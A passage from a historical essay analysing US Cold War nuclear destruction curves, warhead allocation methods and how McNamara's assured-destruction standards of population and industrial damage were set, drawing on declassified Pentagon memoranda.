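If each warhead must add at least 90,000 deaths, the largest city gets three warheads, the middle one two and the smallest none. This is the same division of five warheads as in the table. To plan for a larger force, the analyst lowers the threshold until the total matches the number of warheads available. Because every city has the same threshold, a problem involving hundreds of cities can be solved one city at a time.

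Everett called the method "fail-safe", meaning that any solution it finds is correct. For example, every plan that uses five warheads receives the same total penalty, so a five-warhead plan that killed more people would have scored higher and been selected instead.

But the method can't find a plan for every number of warheads. For example, a fourth city might have 180,000 people and defences that stop the first two warheads. The third warhead then kills 90,000 people, the fourth 45,000 and the fifth 22,500. Four warheads give the best average, 33,750 deaths each. If the number of deaths required per warhead is slightly higher than that, the city gets none and the plan uses nine warheads. If it is slightly lower, the city gets four and the plan uses 13. No value gives a plan for 10, 11 or 12 warheads. With hundreds of cities and hundreds of warheads, gaps like this should matter much less.

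Code 50 used Everett's method, with some rules of thumb to speed up the search. To keep the problem small, it sorted each side's cities and weapons into at most 48 types, so that similar cities shared one calculation. In its model of defended cities, the defenders could not tell warheads from decoys, and nothing got through until their interceptors ran out. If a city had 50 interceptors and each missile carried ten objects, the first five missiles would only use up the interceptors.

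The rule for choosing targets can change the result considerably. *Damage Limiting* includes a calculation of a Soviet attack on a United States that had spent about $15 billion on fallout shelters and on defences for 15 urban areas. A Soviet planner maximising damage would destroy many undefended cities before attacking the defended ones. If the planner instead attacked cities strictly in order of value, using the weapons needed to get through each defence, up to 28 percent more of American industry would survive.

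Undefended cities are simpler. Applying the half-kill rule to the 1,000 rank-size cities shows how much the damage function matters by itself.

| Warheads delivered | One warhead destroys a city | Each warhead kills half of those left |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69% | 51% |
| 200 | 79% | 60% |
| 400 | 88% | 69% |
| 800 | 97% | 79% |

The attacker now needs about four times as many warheads for the same damage, but each doubling still adds about 9 points. Estimating how many warheads are enough therefore requires an accurate damage function, even though the curve's general shape hardly depends on it.

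### Adding up the damage

The main calculation for the Soviet Union in the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's September 1964 study projected the 1959 data forward to an expected 1970 population of 244 million. The analysts chose city targets to kill as many people as possible with one-megaton weapons. They assumed that the whole Soviet population had fallout shelters and that the United States was also exploding 2,500 megatons on military targets. After targeting every city of more than 50,000 people, they used an average of one and a quarter weapons on each smaller town and expected to kill 90 percent of its inhabitants.

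| Megatons delivered on cities | Share of all Soviet citizens killed | Share of urban population killed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 15% |
| 325 | 20% | 33% |
| 790 | 30% | 50% |
| 1,625 | 40% | 68% |
| About 5,500 | 50% | 85% |

Every weapon had a yield of one megaton, so the first column gives both the number of warheads and the number of equivalent megatons. The attacker had to begin striking small towns to kill more than about 30 percent of the population.

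Interpolating in the table gives a death toll of about 22 percent of the population for 400 warheads. McNamara said in 1967 that 400 would kill more than a third. Shelters could explain the difference. The analysts calculated that the shelters would save about 22 percent of the population, so without them 400 warheads would kill perhaps 44 percent. McNamara's figure lies between the two, although his analysts may also have changed other inputs.

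### Redefining industry

In 1965 McNamara's staff changed how they measured Soviet industrial capacity, which changed the industrial half of the curve even though the weapons and cities stayed the same. Their earlier index combined total industrial output with "war support industries". In the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), a draft memorandum to the President, they dropped the war industries and counted gross industrial product alone.

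The war industries were concentrated in a few places, so a small number of weapons had appeared to destroy a large share of Soviet capacity. As an invented example, suppose that 50 cities hold 80 percent of the war industries but only 40 percent of all output. Destroying them removes 60 percent of an index that weights the two equally, but only 40 percent of output. The new definition lowered the estimated industrial damage at every size of attack, and McNamara defended it as a more consistent measure of Soviet industry as a whole. The same revision used newer population data, which somewhat raised the estimated deaths from smaller attacks.

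The redefinition moved the industrial curve down, so destroying half of Soviet industry took more warheads than under the previous year's definition. Neither definition is obviously right, because war industries matter more if the aim is to stop a country fighting, and general output matters more if the aim is to threaten its survival as a modern society.

### Counting people differently

Assumptions about where people are and how well they are protected can move the population curve as much as the number of warheads does. Some evidence comes from *The Effects of Nuclear War*, published in 1979 by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which has an appendix summarising calculations by the Pentagon, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the intelligence agencies. The table compares these findings with those from 1964.

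| Change to the calculation | Population curve moves | Size of the effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give all Soviet citizens fallout shelters | Down | About 22% of the population survive who would have died | Director of Defense Research and Engineering |
| Use the expected 1970 population instead of 1959 | Up | About 25% fewer megatons needed to kill a quarter of the population | Director of Defense Research and Engineering |
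| Evacuate Soviet cities before the attack | Down | Deaths fall from 26% to between 9% and 14% | *The Effects of Nuclear War* |
| Use more detailed data on where people live | Up | No separate estimate | *The Effects of Nuclear War* |

The second row reflects Soviet citizens moving to towns, which analysts expected to raise the urban share of the population from 48 percent in 1959 to 57 percent in 1970. The evacuation row describes an American attack on military and economic targets, and both figures come from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. It is doubtful how much evacuation would help in practice, because the calculation stopped after one strike from each side and ignored the problem of keeping people sheltered for weeks.

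For the same kind of attack on a Soviet population that had not evacuated, the agencies estimated that 20 to 40 percent of people would die. The lowest estimate assumed that American forces were on ordinary alert and used only 40-kiloton weapons on economic targets. The highest assumed a larger attack and worse shelter, and used more detailed population data. If the United States also targeted the population, the estimates rose to between 40 and 50 percent. Analysts using official data could therefore disagree by a factor of two about the deaths from broadly similar attacks, but the results don't form a new curve because the attacks differed in size and targets.

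The agencies also warned that most of what they had left out would raise the toll. They counted immediate deaths and damage because they could not calculate whether a country could recover, although they thought recovery would be a more meaningful measure.

### Leaving out fire

The largest dispute about the inputs concerns fire, which analysts deliberately left out. *Damage Limiting* excluded high-altitude explosions designed to increase the heat reaching the ground, because planners had less confidence in their effects. Schmidt noted that most studies neglected fire and fallout to keep the mathematics manageable, and he did the same. Code 50 counted only blast on the intended target. The September 1964 study included deaths from fallout, but its assumptions about shelters kept the number low.

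Hillerman described Code 50's choice as conservative from the attacker's point of view. A planner who needs to be sure of destroying a city should count only effects that are certain, and blast is easier to predict than fire, which depends on weather, buildings and fuel. But a cautious estimate of damage per warhead also raises the estimate of how many warheads to buy.

Feiveson and colleagues argued that the caution had gone too far. They examined calculations made for McNamara in 1967 and concluded that several times less megatonnage would kill the same number of people. The calculations appeared to leave out fallout and deaths among survivors after the economy collapsed. Feiveson and colleagues counted fire as well as blast, and arrived at about 50 equivalent megatons for half of the Soviet urban area. In the September 1964 study, killing half of the urban population took 790 equivalent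 megatons.

Those two figures measure different things. The 250 warheads in the Princeton estimate, each destroying 50 square kilometres, would together destroy 12,500 square kilometres, which implies a total Soviet urban area of about 25,000. If the estimate was calculated this way, it assumes that every destroyed area lies wholly inside a city and that none overlap. Real cities have irregular edges and many are small, so an actual attack would need more warheads.

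Converting the destroyed area into deaths adds uncertainty. The Princeton group estimated that about 100,000 people live in the area that one such warhead destroys in a typical large city. At that density, 250 warheads would cover 25 million people, or about 9 percent of the Soviet population in 1985. If the figure reflects American cities, and Soviet cities were two to three times as dense, the total would be 50 to 75 million people, or roughly 18 to 27 percent. The estimate supports a requirement well below 790 equivalent megatons, but it doesn't establish that 50 would kill a quarter of the population.

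Lynn Eden, a scholar of nuclear planning, and the physicist Theodore Postol have since argued that fire would usually destroy more than blast for weapons of about 100 kilotons or more. The heat reaching a point is proportional to the yield and falls with the square of the distance, so if the air absorbed none of it, the area heated to a given level would grow in proportion to the yield. The area destroyed by blast grows only with the yield to the power two-thirds, so fire should matter more for larger weapons. The equivalent megaton measures blast, so it understates the damage from large weapons if fire does most of it.

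Including fire damage moves the population curve to the left, because fewer warheads have the same effect. It cannot raise the total an attacker can destroy, because the number of people and factories stays the same. The correction supports McNamara's argument, since if 400 delivered warheads were enough with blast alone, fewer would be enough with fire included.

Another assumption, by contrast, raises the curve. In all of these calculations, the attacker has good information and an efficient plan, and sends each warhead where it will kill or destroy most. Analysts working for the Director of Defense Research and Engineering recognised that a real attacker might plan badly, or might be unwilling to leave the largest defended cities standing while it destroyed smaller ones. Either would lower the curve, and in their calculations for the United States the effect was greatest for attacks of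 up to 200 to 400 missiles.

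## Diminishing returns, the knee and the flat of the curve

Alain Enthoven answered the question of how much is enough with what he called a "flat-of-the-curve" argument. He told American Heritage that the line on his graph of targets destroyed against dollars spent gets very flat as spending rises, because "you've shot at everything that's worth shooting at". The *flat of the curve* is the range where more warheads or more money add almost no damage.

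His explanation is that the attacker runs out of targets, which is a fact about the country under attack, and that some remaining targets are not worth a missile, which depends on what the planner wants and what missiles cost. His numbers fit the claim about running out of targets fairly well for Soviet industry, but not for the Soviet population.

### The Enthoven–Smith table

Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who worked in the same Pentagon office, published the numbers in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). They assumed that the Soviet Union struck first and that the United States then delivered warheads of one equivalent megaton each. The last two columns below, calculated from theirs, give marginal destruction in percentage points for each 100 warheads added since the previous row.

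| Delivered warheads | Population killed | Industry destroyed | Extra population killed per 100 warheads | Extra industry destroyed per 100 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% | 15 | 59 |
| 200 | 21% | 72% | 6 | 13 |
| 400 | 30% | 76% | 4.5 | 2 |
| 800 | 39% | 77% | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,200 | 44% | 77% | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1,600 | 47% | 77% | 0.75 | 0 |

The State Department quotes the rows for 100 and 200 warheads, and notes that McNamara used the same estimates in his annual statements to Congress. Writers on nuclear strategy usually reproduce the book's figures for 400 warheads and above. The percentages in those rows are within three points of earlier estimates in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, the memorandum that McNamara sent President Johnson in December 1964. In that memorandum, his staff estimated that 400 one-megaton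 warheads would kill 68 million of 240 million Soviet citizens, or 28 percent, and destroy 74 percent of industry. For 1,600 warheads, the estimates were 49 and 80 percent.

The staff's 1964 estimates and the book's figures differ more for small attacks. In 1964 the staff expected 100 warheads to kill 10 percent of the population and destroy half of industry, compared with 15 and 59 percent in the book. McNamara's public figures for 400 warheads in 1967, over a third of the population and half of industry, match neither set. His staff had lowered its industrial estimates in 1965 after redefining industry, so the book's higher figures probably come from a further revision. But the curve kept its general shape. In the 1965 memorandum, the Office of the Secretary of Defense wrote that additional warheads beyond a certain number, which censors later removed, "do not appreciably change the results".

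In the Enthoven–Smith table, industrial destruction levels off sharply. The first 200 warheads destroy 72 percent of industry, and the next 1,400 add only five points. The growth in deaths only slows. The first 200 warheads kill 21 percent of the population and the next 1,400 kill another 26 percent, so most of the deaths come after industrial destruction has nearly stopped rising. From 200 warheads onwards, each doubling of the attack kills another eight or nine percent of the population.

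Percentages also make the right-hand end of the population curve look flatter than it is. The first hundred warheads in the table would kill 15 percent of the population, or 37 million people, which is 370,000 per warhead. The last 400 would kill more than seven million, or about 18,500 per warhead. That is a twentieth of the earlier rate, but the total would still be one of the worst massacres in history.

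The two columns differ because Soviet industry was much more concentrated than the Soviet population. The 1964 memorandum included a count of both by city:

| Largest Soviet cities | People | Share of population | Share of industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3 million | 8% | 25% |
| 50 | 44.7 million | 18% | 52% |
| 100 | 58.7 million | 24% | 64% |
| 200 | 73.4 million | 30% | 73% |

An attacker that had destroyed all 200 cities would have little industry left to hit, but 70 percent of the people lived outside those cities. The highest figure in the industrial column is still not a physical limit, because in the 1964 calculation the warheads were aimed where they would kill the most people, and the damage to industry was a by-product. A planner aiming at factories could presumably have destroyed more than 80 percent of them with 1,600 warheads.

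Officials who disagreed about the right number of weapons could still be proposing much the same threat to industry. Brookings lists Admiral Burke's 232 warheads, General Maxwell Taylor's "few hundred" missiles, which it counts as 300, and McNamara's 400 equivalent megatons. If each warhead is one megaton, interpolating in the Enthoven–Smith table shows that these forces would destroy about 73, 74 and 76 percent of Soviet industry. McNamara's force is 72 percent larger than Burke's but would destroy only three percentage points more. The three forces would kill about 22, 26 and 30 percent of the population, and McNamara's would kill nearly 19 million more people than Burke's.

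### Four ideas that look alike on a graph

When people say that a curve levels off, they may mean any of four things:

- Diminishing returns: each extra warhead destroys less than the one before.
- An upper bound: no number of warheads can destroy more than a certain total.
- A knee: the curve appears to turn from steep to flat at some point.
- An optimum: at some number, one more warhead would cost more than its damage is worth.

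A curve can have diminishing returns and no upper bound. Suppose the rank-size list of cities in the earlier example went on forever. Each warhead would do less damage than the one before, but the total, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … times the population of the largest city, would grow without limit, though very slowly. Killing ten times the population of the largest city would take 12,367 warheads, and killing twenty times would take about 272 million.

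A curve can also have an upper bound without diminishing returns. Suppose a country has 100 isolated factories of equal value, each of which can be destroyed by one warhead. The hundredth warhead does as much damage as the first, and the next one does none, so the curve has a clear knee at 100. Anyone who thinks a factory is worth more than a warhead will want exactly 100 warheads, however much more they think it is worth.

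The industrial column of the Enthoven–Smith table is roughly like the example of the 100 factories, while the population column is more like the endless list of cities. Deaths cannot exceed the total population, but that bound is a long way off. In the 1964 estimates, 1,600 warheads would kill 97 million of the 140 million people expected to live in Soviet towns and cities. With fallout shelters for the whole country, the staff expected 100, 200, 400 and 800 warheads to kill 17, 32, 51 and 74 million people, so each doubling killed more additional people than the previous one. Returns per warhead diminished throughout that range, but the curve had not begun to approach its bound.

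In *Increasing Returns in Military Production Functions*, the RAND economist Hoag (1967) explained why diminishing returns are reliable for cities. A planner with a spare missile can add a smaller city to the list, which Hoag called the extensive margin, or send a second missile to a large city, which he called the intensive margin. The second missile adds damage and insures against the first one failing. Either use is worth less than the earlier missiles were. The argument holds because cities stay where they are, and Hoag noted that no society had shown much interest in dispersing them. Missile defences can prevent diminishing returns over some range, as in the earlier example of the defended city.

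He thought cities were the easy case for diminishing returns. He expected returns to increase when similar forces fight each other, such as fighter aircraft against fighter aircraft, because a lead in firepower gives a more than proportional advantage in combat and raises the morale of the side that has it. Diminishing returns apply to some military tasks, so an analyst has to check for them case by case.

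McNamara told the President in 1965 that successive additions to his damage-limitation programs had diminishing marginal value. But the same memorandum included estimates for four programs of increasing size, and in those estimates the returns first fall and then rise.

| Ten-year cost of damage limitation | American deaths in a Soviet first strike | Lives saved per extra $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
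| $1.4 billion | 130–135 million | – |
| $3.6 billion | 110–115 million | 9 million |
| $28.1 billion | 80–95 million | 1 million |
| $35.7 billion | 50–80 million | 3 million |

The last column uses the midpoints of the ranges, which are wide enough by the end that the rise may not be real. The rise could also reflect the heavy cost of developing a missile defence before it protects anyone. These estimates assume that the Soviet Union would expand its forces no more than was then expected. If it greatly enlarged them in response, 75 to 100 million Americans would die even with the largest program.

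### Why the knee moves

Where a person sees the knee in a curve depends on where the graph ends, because the eye judges steepness against the frame of the graph.

One way to make the idea exact is to draw a straight line from the origin to the end of the curve, and find where the curve rises furthest above it. Up to that point, each warhead does more than the average damage of all the warheads on the graph. After it, each does less. Take the rank-size country of 1,000 cities again, where one warhead destroys any city. If the graph ends at M warheads, the knee is at about

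knee = M ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

| Graph ends at | Apparent knee | Urban population destroyed at the knee |
|---|---|---|
| 100 warheads | 19 warheads | 47% |
| 200 | 34 | 55% |
| 400 | 60 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 133 | 73% |

The country and the weapons are the same in every row. The curve appears to bend at about 19 warheads when the graph runs to 100, and at about 133 when it runs to 1,000. If each doubling of the warhead count takes up the same width on the graph, the curve becomes almost a straight line and the knee disappears.

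The knee in the population column of the Enthoven–Smith table also depends on where the table ends. If only the table's rows are candidates, the knee is at 100 warheads when the table ends at 400, at 200 when it ends at 800, and at 400 when it ends at 1,600. The published table ends at 1,600, and 400 is the number McNamara used in public. The match may well be a coincidence, but the bend at 400 is not independent evidence for choosing that number.

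The knee is more stable for industry. It stays at 200 warheads whether the table ends at 800, 1,200 or 1,600, and if industrial destruction held at 77 percent, it would stay there until the table ran to nearly 4,000. Soviet industry was concentrated enough to put a real bend in the curve. The argument for stopping at the knee is therefore reasonable for industry, but for population the knee is mostly an artefact of the graph.

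### Putting a price on the next warhead

Even a real knee shows only where returns fall quickly. To find an optimum, the planner has to know what an additional percentage point of damage is worth and what a delivered warhead costs, and keep buying until

value of one more point × points added by the next warhead = cost of the next delivered warhead

In the 1965 memorandum, McNamara's staff estimated that being able to deliver 400 one-megaton warheads after a Soviet attack would cost $16.8 billion over ten years, or $42 million per warhead. Applying that average to every warhead in the Enthoven–Smith table gives the cost of each extra point of damage.

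| Warheads added | Cost | Cost per extra point of population | Cost per extra point of industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 100th | $4.2 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 101st to 200th | $4.2 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 201st to 400th | $8.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 401st to 800th | $16.8 billion | $1.9 billion | $16.8 billion |
| 801st to 1,200th | $16.8 billion | $3.4 billion | No gain |
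| 1,201st to 1,600th | $16.8 billion | $5.6 billion | No gain |

Adding to an existing force probably cost less than the average. In 1964 the Department of Defense estimated that 200 more Minuteman II missiles would cost $1.3 billion over five years, or $6.5 million each, without allowing for missiles that failed or that the Soviets destroyed. But a lower price would only reduce every cost in the table proportionally, and would not determine where to stop. A planner willing to pay $1 billion for each point of population would stop at 400 warheads, one willing to pay $2 billion would stop at 800, and one willing to pay $6 billion would buy all 1,600.

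Nobody knew the right figure or how to estimate it. The planner was paying for the threat's effect on Soviet leaders, not for deaths as such. If a threat to kill 20 percent of their people would already deter them, a threat to kill 40 percent might add nothing. The curve that matters for deterrence relates damage to fear, and the Pentagon never had data for it.

A cost estimate can also be wrong because it leaves out some of the costs. Hoag gave the example of a new bomb that does the work of two old ones but costs more than two. Compared bomb for bomb, it is a poor purchase, but it halves the number of flights needed, and the saving in aircraft may be much larger than the extra cost of the bombs. The result of McNamara's comparison of Minuteman and Polaris similarly depended on the size of the Soviet attack. Polaris did better after a heavy attack, but after a light one, a thousand pounds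 of reliable, surviving Minuteman payload would cost $6.9 million, less than a quarter of the Polaris figure. Enthoven's graph has dollars on its horizontal axis, so its shape depends on what the Soviets are expected to do. A graph of damage against delivered warheads avoids this problem by leaving out the price.

### A requirement in place of an optimum

The Pentagon dealt with the missing value by setting a requirement. Once the Secretary of Defense had decided how much destruction was enough, further damage counted for nothing and planners could read the curve backwards. Interpolating in the Enthoven–Smith table, the standard's upper figure of 25 percent of the population corresponds to about 290 delivered warheads, and fewer than 100 would destroy the required half of industry. (Whether the table itself suggested the percentages is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

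Enthoven had criticised this kind of reasoning before he joined the Pentagon. In *Defense Planning and Organization*, Enthoven and Rowen (1961) wrote that the services behaved less like a household with a fixed income than like a college student supported by his father. The student asks for law books one day and a car the next, and how much he gets depends on how much he asks for. The services likewise defended their "requirements" as needs, without having to choose between them within a known budget. Four years later McNamara's staff wrote that the United States must have an assured destruction capability "regardless of the costs or the difficulties involved".

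Assured destruction was still a better sort of requirement than the ones Enthoven and Rowen had in mind, because it was numerical and anyone could calculate when a force met it. It was also fairly cheap to meet, since it fell on a part of the curve where extra damage did not yet cost very much. But planners who follow a requirement and planners who seek an optimum decide differently when conditions change. The 1965 memorandum estimated that if the Soviets built many more missiles and a large missile defence, the cost of being able to deliver 400 warheads would rise from $16.8 billion to $28.5 billion. A planner following the requirement would pay the extra $11.7 billion and still deliver 400. A planner who values each point of population at $2 billion would plan to deliver 800 at the lower cost but only 400 at the higher one, because each warhead costs more and does no more damage.

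McNamara described damage limitation, which had no natural requirement, in terms of an optimum. He wrote in 1964 that each program should grow only until its last dollar saved no more lives than the same dollar would save elsewhere. He added that diminishing returns set a "practical limit" on total spending when weighed against the country's other needs. Without those other needs, there would always be a reason to spend another billion dollars, because it would still save some lives, though fewer than the last billion.

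### The case against buying more

Where the curve is completely flat, more warheads add no damage, so they are not worth paying for, whatever their price and however highly one values damage. In the Enthoven–Smith table, this is true of industry beyond 800 warheads, apart from any small gain hidden by rounding. Even someone who considers Soviet factories the only thing worth threatening, and would pay almost anything to threaten them, has no reason to want 1,600 delivered warheads rather than 800.

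The argument is weaker for population, because extra warheads always kill more people. Doubling the attack from 800 to 1,600 warheads raises deaths from 39 to 47 percent of the population. Anyone who wants the extra 800 warheads for deterrence has to explain why Soviet leaders would accept the smaller loss but not the larger one. That is hard to do, but it depends on a judgment about Soviet leaders that can't be made from a destruction curve.

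In practice, the argument put the burden of proof on whoever wanted more. When Gordon questioned the Minutemen beyond 950, he cited McNamara's own analysis and the $571 million in new budget authority for 1965 that Gordon's proposed changes to the program would save. He did not try to show that 950 was the right number. To answer him, the Air Force had to find another use for the extra missiles or a reason to doubt that the first 950 would be enough.

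The destruction curve covers only attacks on cities, so it has no bearing on whether more missiles are useful against missile silos. It also starts from warheads that have already arrived, so uncertainty about how many will arrive can justify a much larger force even if everyone agrees on the damage they would do. In 1965 McNamara's staff estimated the cost of making up for less effective missiles, supposing a force that was only just large enough for assured destruction. If missiles turned out to be 80 percent as effective as expected, buying enough extra missiles to compensate would cost about $0.8 billion. At 60 percent it would cost $2 billion, at 40 percent $4.5 billion and at 20 percent $12 billion. These figures match the cost of starting with a force worth about $3 billion and adding enough missiles to restore the original number of effective ones. At 20 percent effectiveness, that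 requires a force five times the original size.

Insurance against such cases could easily have used up all the savings from stopping at the flat of the curve. According to Enthoven, McNamara limited this expense in the early 1960s by approving an additional Minuteman missile factory that his staff expected never to use. If the Soviet force turned out to be much larger than predicted, the factory would shorten the time needed to respond, and it cost far less than building missiles against a threat that might not appear.

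The curve is a worse guide to cutting an existing force, because it doesn't show which loss of damage is the first that matters. The Enthoven–Smith figures imply that going from 1,600 delivered warheads to 800 would not measurably reduce industrial damage, so a planner who cared only about industry could readily make that cut. Going on to 400 would reduce the damage by one percentage point, and going on to 200 would reduce it by another four.

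## Where the 20–25 percent and 50 percent standards came from

The destruction curve can show how many warheads a country needs only after someone has decided how much destruction is enough. McNamara made that decision, and he changed the figures at least twice between 1963 and 1968. His analysts may have set the standard at the level of damage where returns dropped. Or McNamara may have first judged what would deter Soviet leaders, or settled on a missile force for other reasons, and then used the curve to defend his decision. The documents suggest that the percentages were mostly a judgment, while the planning figure of 400 delivered warheads came from the curve.

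### The official figures in order

In September 1961 McNamara listed 200 "urban-industrial aim points" and gave them top priority along with 150 bomber bases, because the ability to destroy them was "our power to deter attacks on our own cities". He estimated how many people his force would kill, but did not specify what number or percentage would be enough.

By the end of August 1963, assured destruction had become the Pentagon's main argument for its missiles. According to Kaysen's summary of the August memorandum, published by the State Department, American forces had to be able to kill "a sufficient fraction" of the Soviet population and destroy a sufficient fraction of industry, even under pessimistic assumptions. The summary contains no numbers, but McNamara supplied them in a new draft on 13 November, which Gordon described to President Johnson. After a Soviet first strike, the United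 States should still be able to kill 30 percent of the Soviet population, or 68 million people, and destroy 150 cities, half of Soviet industry, and the controls of the government and the armed forces.

In the Department of Defense memorandum of December 1964, McNamara lowered the figure for population and raised the one for industry. He wrote that the question of how much destruction would deter "cannot be answered precisely", but he thought it reasonable to assume that destroying "say, 25 percent" of the population, or 55 million people, and "more than two-thirds" of industrial capacity would mean "the destruction of the Soviet Union as a national society". The two population figures don't quite match, because 55 million is only 23 percent of the 240 million people he assumed elsewhere in the memorandum.

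In November 1965 the Office of the Secretary of Defense stated the objective without a percentage, writing that the government "cannot and need not state with precision" how much destruction was required. In his draft for the fiscal 1968 budget, McNamara seems to have given a figure again, but censors have deleted it. Enthoven and Smith later published the standard that the State Department quotes, 20 to 25 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry.

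| Date | Population | Industry | Other wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1961 | No percentage | No percentage | 200 urban-industrial aim points |
| August 1963 | "A sufficient fraction" | A sufficient fraction | Under pessimistic assumptions |
| November 1963 | 30% (68 million) | 50% | 150 cities, and government and military controls |
| December 1964 | 25% (55 million) | More than two-thirds | End of the Soviet Union "as a national society" |
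| November 1965 | No percentage | No percentage | "Cannot and need not state with precision" |
| Late 1960s | 20–25% | 50% | – |

The population figure fell each time, while the industrial figure rose and then returned to where it had started. Michael Krepon, an arms-control specialist, gives a simpler history in his 2011 post *Assured Destruction*, in which McNamara began with 25 to 30 percent of the population and two-thirds of industry and later lowered both a little. This history omits the 50 percent industrial figure from 1963.

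The percentages are also hard to compare because the test changed. In November 1963 the Pentagon checked its forces under pessimistic conditions, in which even 1,400 Minutemen, with the bombers and submarines, would destroy only 54 percent of Soviet industry. No force under consideration could have met a requirement of two-thirds. By December 1964 the industrial requirement had gone up by a third, but the test was much easier to pass because McNamara used "the most likely planning factors". On those assumptions, the missiles he had already authorised would kill 105 million people and destroy about 78 percent of industry after a Soviet first strike.

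### Kaysen's comment on the missile force

The November figures came less than three weeks after a White House critique of the August memorandum. The State Department's *October 1963*, a list of documents from that month, identifies the critique as a 25 October note from Kaysen to McGeorge Bundy, the President's national security adviser. A month later, Major W. Y. Smith confirmed in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy* that Kaysen had shown him the comments.

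Kaysen reproduced the Pentagon's estimates of what American forces could do in a 1969 second strike if the number of Minutemen varied and everything else stayed the same. Gordon's memorandum includes the Pentagon's revised estimates from November. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of the Soviet population killed and the second is the share of industry destroyed.

| Minutemen | Expected conditions, August | Pessimistic conditions, August | Pessimistic conditions, November |
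|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% / 57% | 17% / 30% | 17% / 30% |
| 600 | 59% / 70% | 18% / 32% | – |
| 950 | 68% / 82% | 25% / 45% | 29% / 50% |
| 1,000 | – | – | 30% / 51% |
| 1,200 | 71% / 88% | 30% / 51% | 32% / 53% |
| 1,400 | 73% / 90% | 33% / 55% | 33% / 54% |

The case for going from 950 Minutemen to 1,200 rested on the pessimistic columns, where returns increase at first. In the August estimates, the first 600 Minutemen add one percentage point to the deaths and the next 350 add seven, likely because the early missiles would mostly absorb the Soviet attack. The Department of Defense's *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967* (1961), a less censored copy of McNamara's 1961 memorandum, includes a pessimistic case in which the Soviets would destroy 70 percent of the Minutemen in fixed silos and 90 percent of the larger Titan missiles before launch. So damage can rise slowly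 and then quickly as a country buys more missiles, even though each additional warhead that arrives adds less damage than the one before.

Kaysen's one-in-64 estimate for the pessimistic case counted six things that would all have to go wrong:

- The Soviets give their whole population fallout shelters and defend 10 to 15 cities against missiles, which Kaysen counted as one event.
- They build as many missiles as American intelligence thought possible.
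- Their missiles are more reliable than expected.
- Their missiles are also more accurate than expected.
- American missiles are less reliable than expected.
- Fewer American missiles than expected survive the attack.

He gave each item an even chance, which he thought was generous to the Pentagon, since it had described each one as the worst outcome consistent with the evidence. If each had a one in four chance instead, the combined chance would be one in 4,096.

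The true figure was probably well above Kaysen's, because the items are not independent and the last would usually follow from the three about Soviet missiles. But his point doesn't depend on the exact figure. The pessimistic case could tempt Soviet leaders to attack only if it were true, they knew it, and they regarded losing 25 percent of their people as acceptable but losing 30 percent as unacceptable.

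Kaysen did not press for the smaller force. The 250 missiles would cost about $1 billion over five years, but the coming budget paid for only 50 of them, so cutting those 50 would save $50 million that year. He also didn't want to give the administration's critics something to attack before an election, citing "Goldwaterism", after the Republican senator Barry Goldwater. He expected Enthoven to respond by finding a way to "change the rationale of the DOD figures without changing the figures".

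He had reason to expect this. His last table compares the missile forces the Pentagon proposed in three successive years with the Soviet targets it expected. The last two rows below come from his text or are calculated from his figures.

| | Proposed in 1961 for 1967 | Proposed in 1962 for 1968 | Proposed in 1963 for 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American long-range missiles | 1,987 | 2,163 | 1,972 |
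| Soviet targets of high urgency | 1,225 | 848 | 750 |
| Fixed Soviet missile targets | 925 | 612 | 550 |
| American missiles per high-urgency target | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Main argument for the force | Counterforce | Damage limitation | Assured destruction |

(The 1,987 is 100 more than the total in McNamara's September 1961 memorandum and may be a misprint or a later addition.) As the Pentagon relied less on the argument that it needed to attack Soviet weapons, it should have needed fewer missiles for each target, but the ratio rose. One innocent explanation is that the Soviets were expected to put more of their missiles in silos, which take more warheads to destroy.

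Smith reminded Bundy that diminishing returns alone are not a reason to stop adding missiles. By the Pentagon's estimates for a war in which the United States struck first, adding 450 Minutemen to the planned 950 would cost about $2.7 billion and save about 45 million more American and West European lives, or roughly $62 per life. By that reasoning, building more missiles was still "profitable." Smith asked whether pricing lives this way was absurd, and answered that the Pentagon's approach must eventually lead to it. With a fixed requirement, McNamara did not have to make this calculation.

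### Whether the force came before the standard

The August estimates look like evidence that McNamara's staff fitted the standard to the force. The Pentagon wanted 1,200 Minutemen, which it expected to kill 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 51 percent of industry under pessimistic conditions. The November draft set the objective at 30 percent and 50 percent, which 1,200 missiles would just meet and 950 would miss. This is roughly what we would expect to see if Kaysen was right about how Enthoven would respond.

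The standard no longer matched 1,200 missiles in the November estimates, because the Pentagon had revised its calculations and 1,000 Minutemen were now enough to meet the objective. The 950 missiles in the existing goal would kill 66 million people, only two million short of the objective. Gordon used these numbers to argue for slowing the program, even though the standard might have been designed to protect the 1,200 missiles. He also pointed out that under expected conditions the United States could meet the objective without any Minutemen, because its other forces would kill 50 percent of the population and destroy 57 percent of industry.

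In 1964 McNamara stopped at 1,000 Minutemen, the number that exactly met the November objective. He may have let the standard decide the size of the force, but Bundy gave a different account in his 1988 book *Danger and Survival*. In a passage Krepon quotes, Bundy wrote that McNamara picked 1,000 as a number that Congress "would find acceptably large" and could not have shown it to be strategically necessary. The politically important alternatives were the Air Force's, which ranged from 2,400 to 10,000 missiles.

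Bundy was writing a quarter of a century later, but Gordon's memorandum supports his account. Gordon listed the arguments he expected against his proposal, and only one, the uncertainty in estimates of Soviet forces, concerned strategy. The others were that the rest of the Joint Chiefs had accepted a number well below the Air Force's, and that Congress and the public might object to a budget with no further build-up. A number that satisfied the Chiefs and Congress didn't have to come from a calculation, but McNamara still needed a calculation to present.

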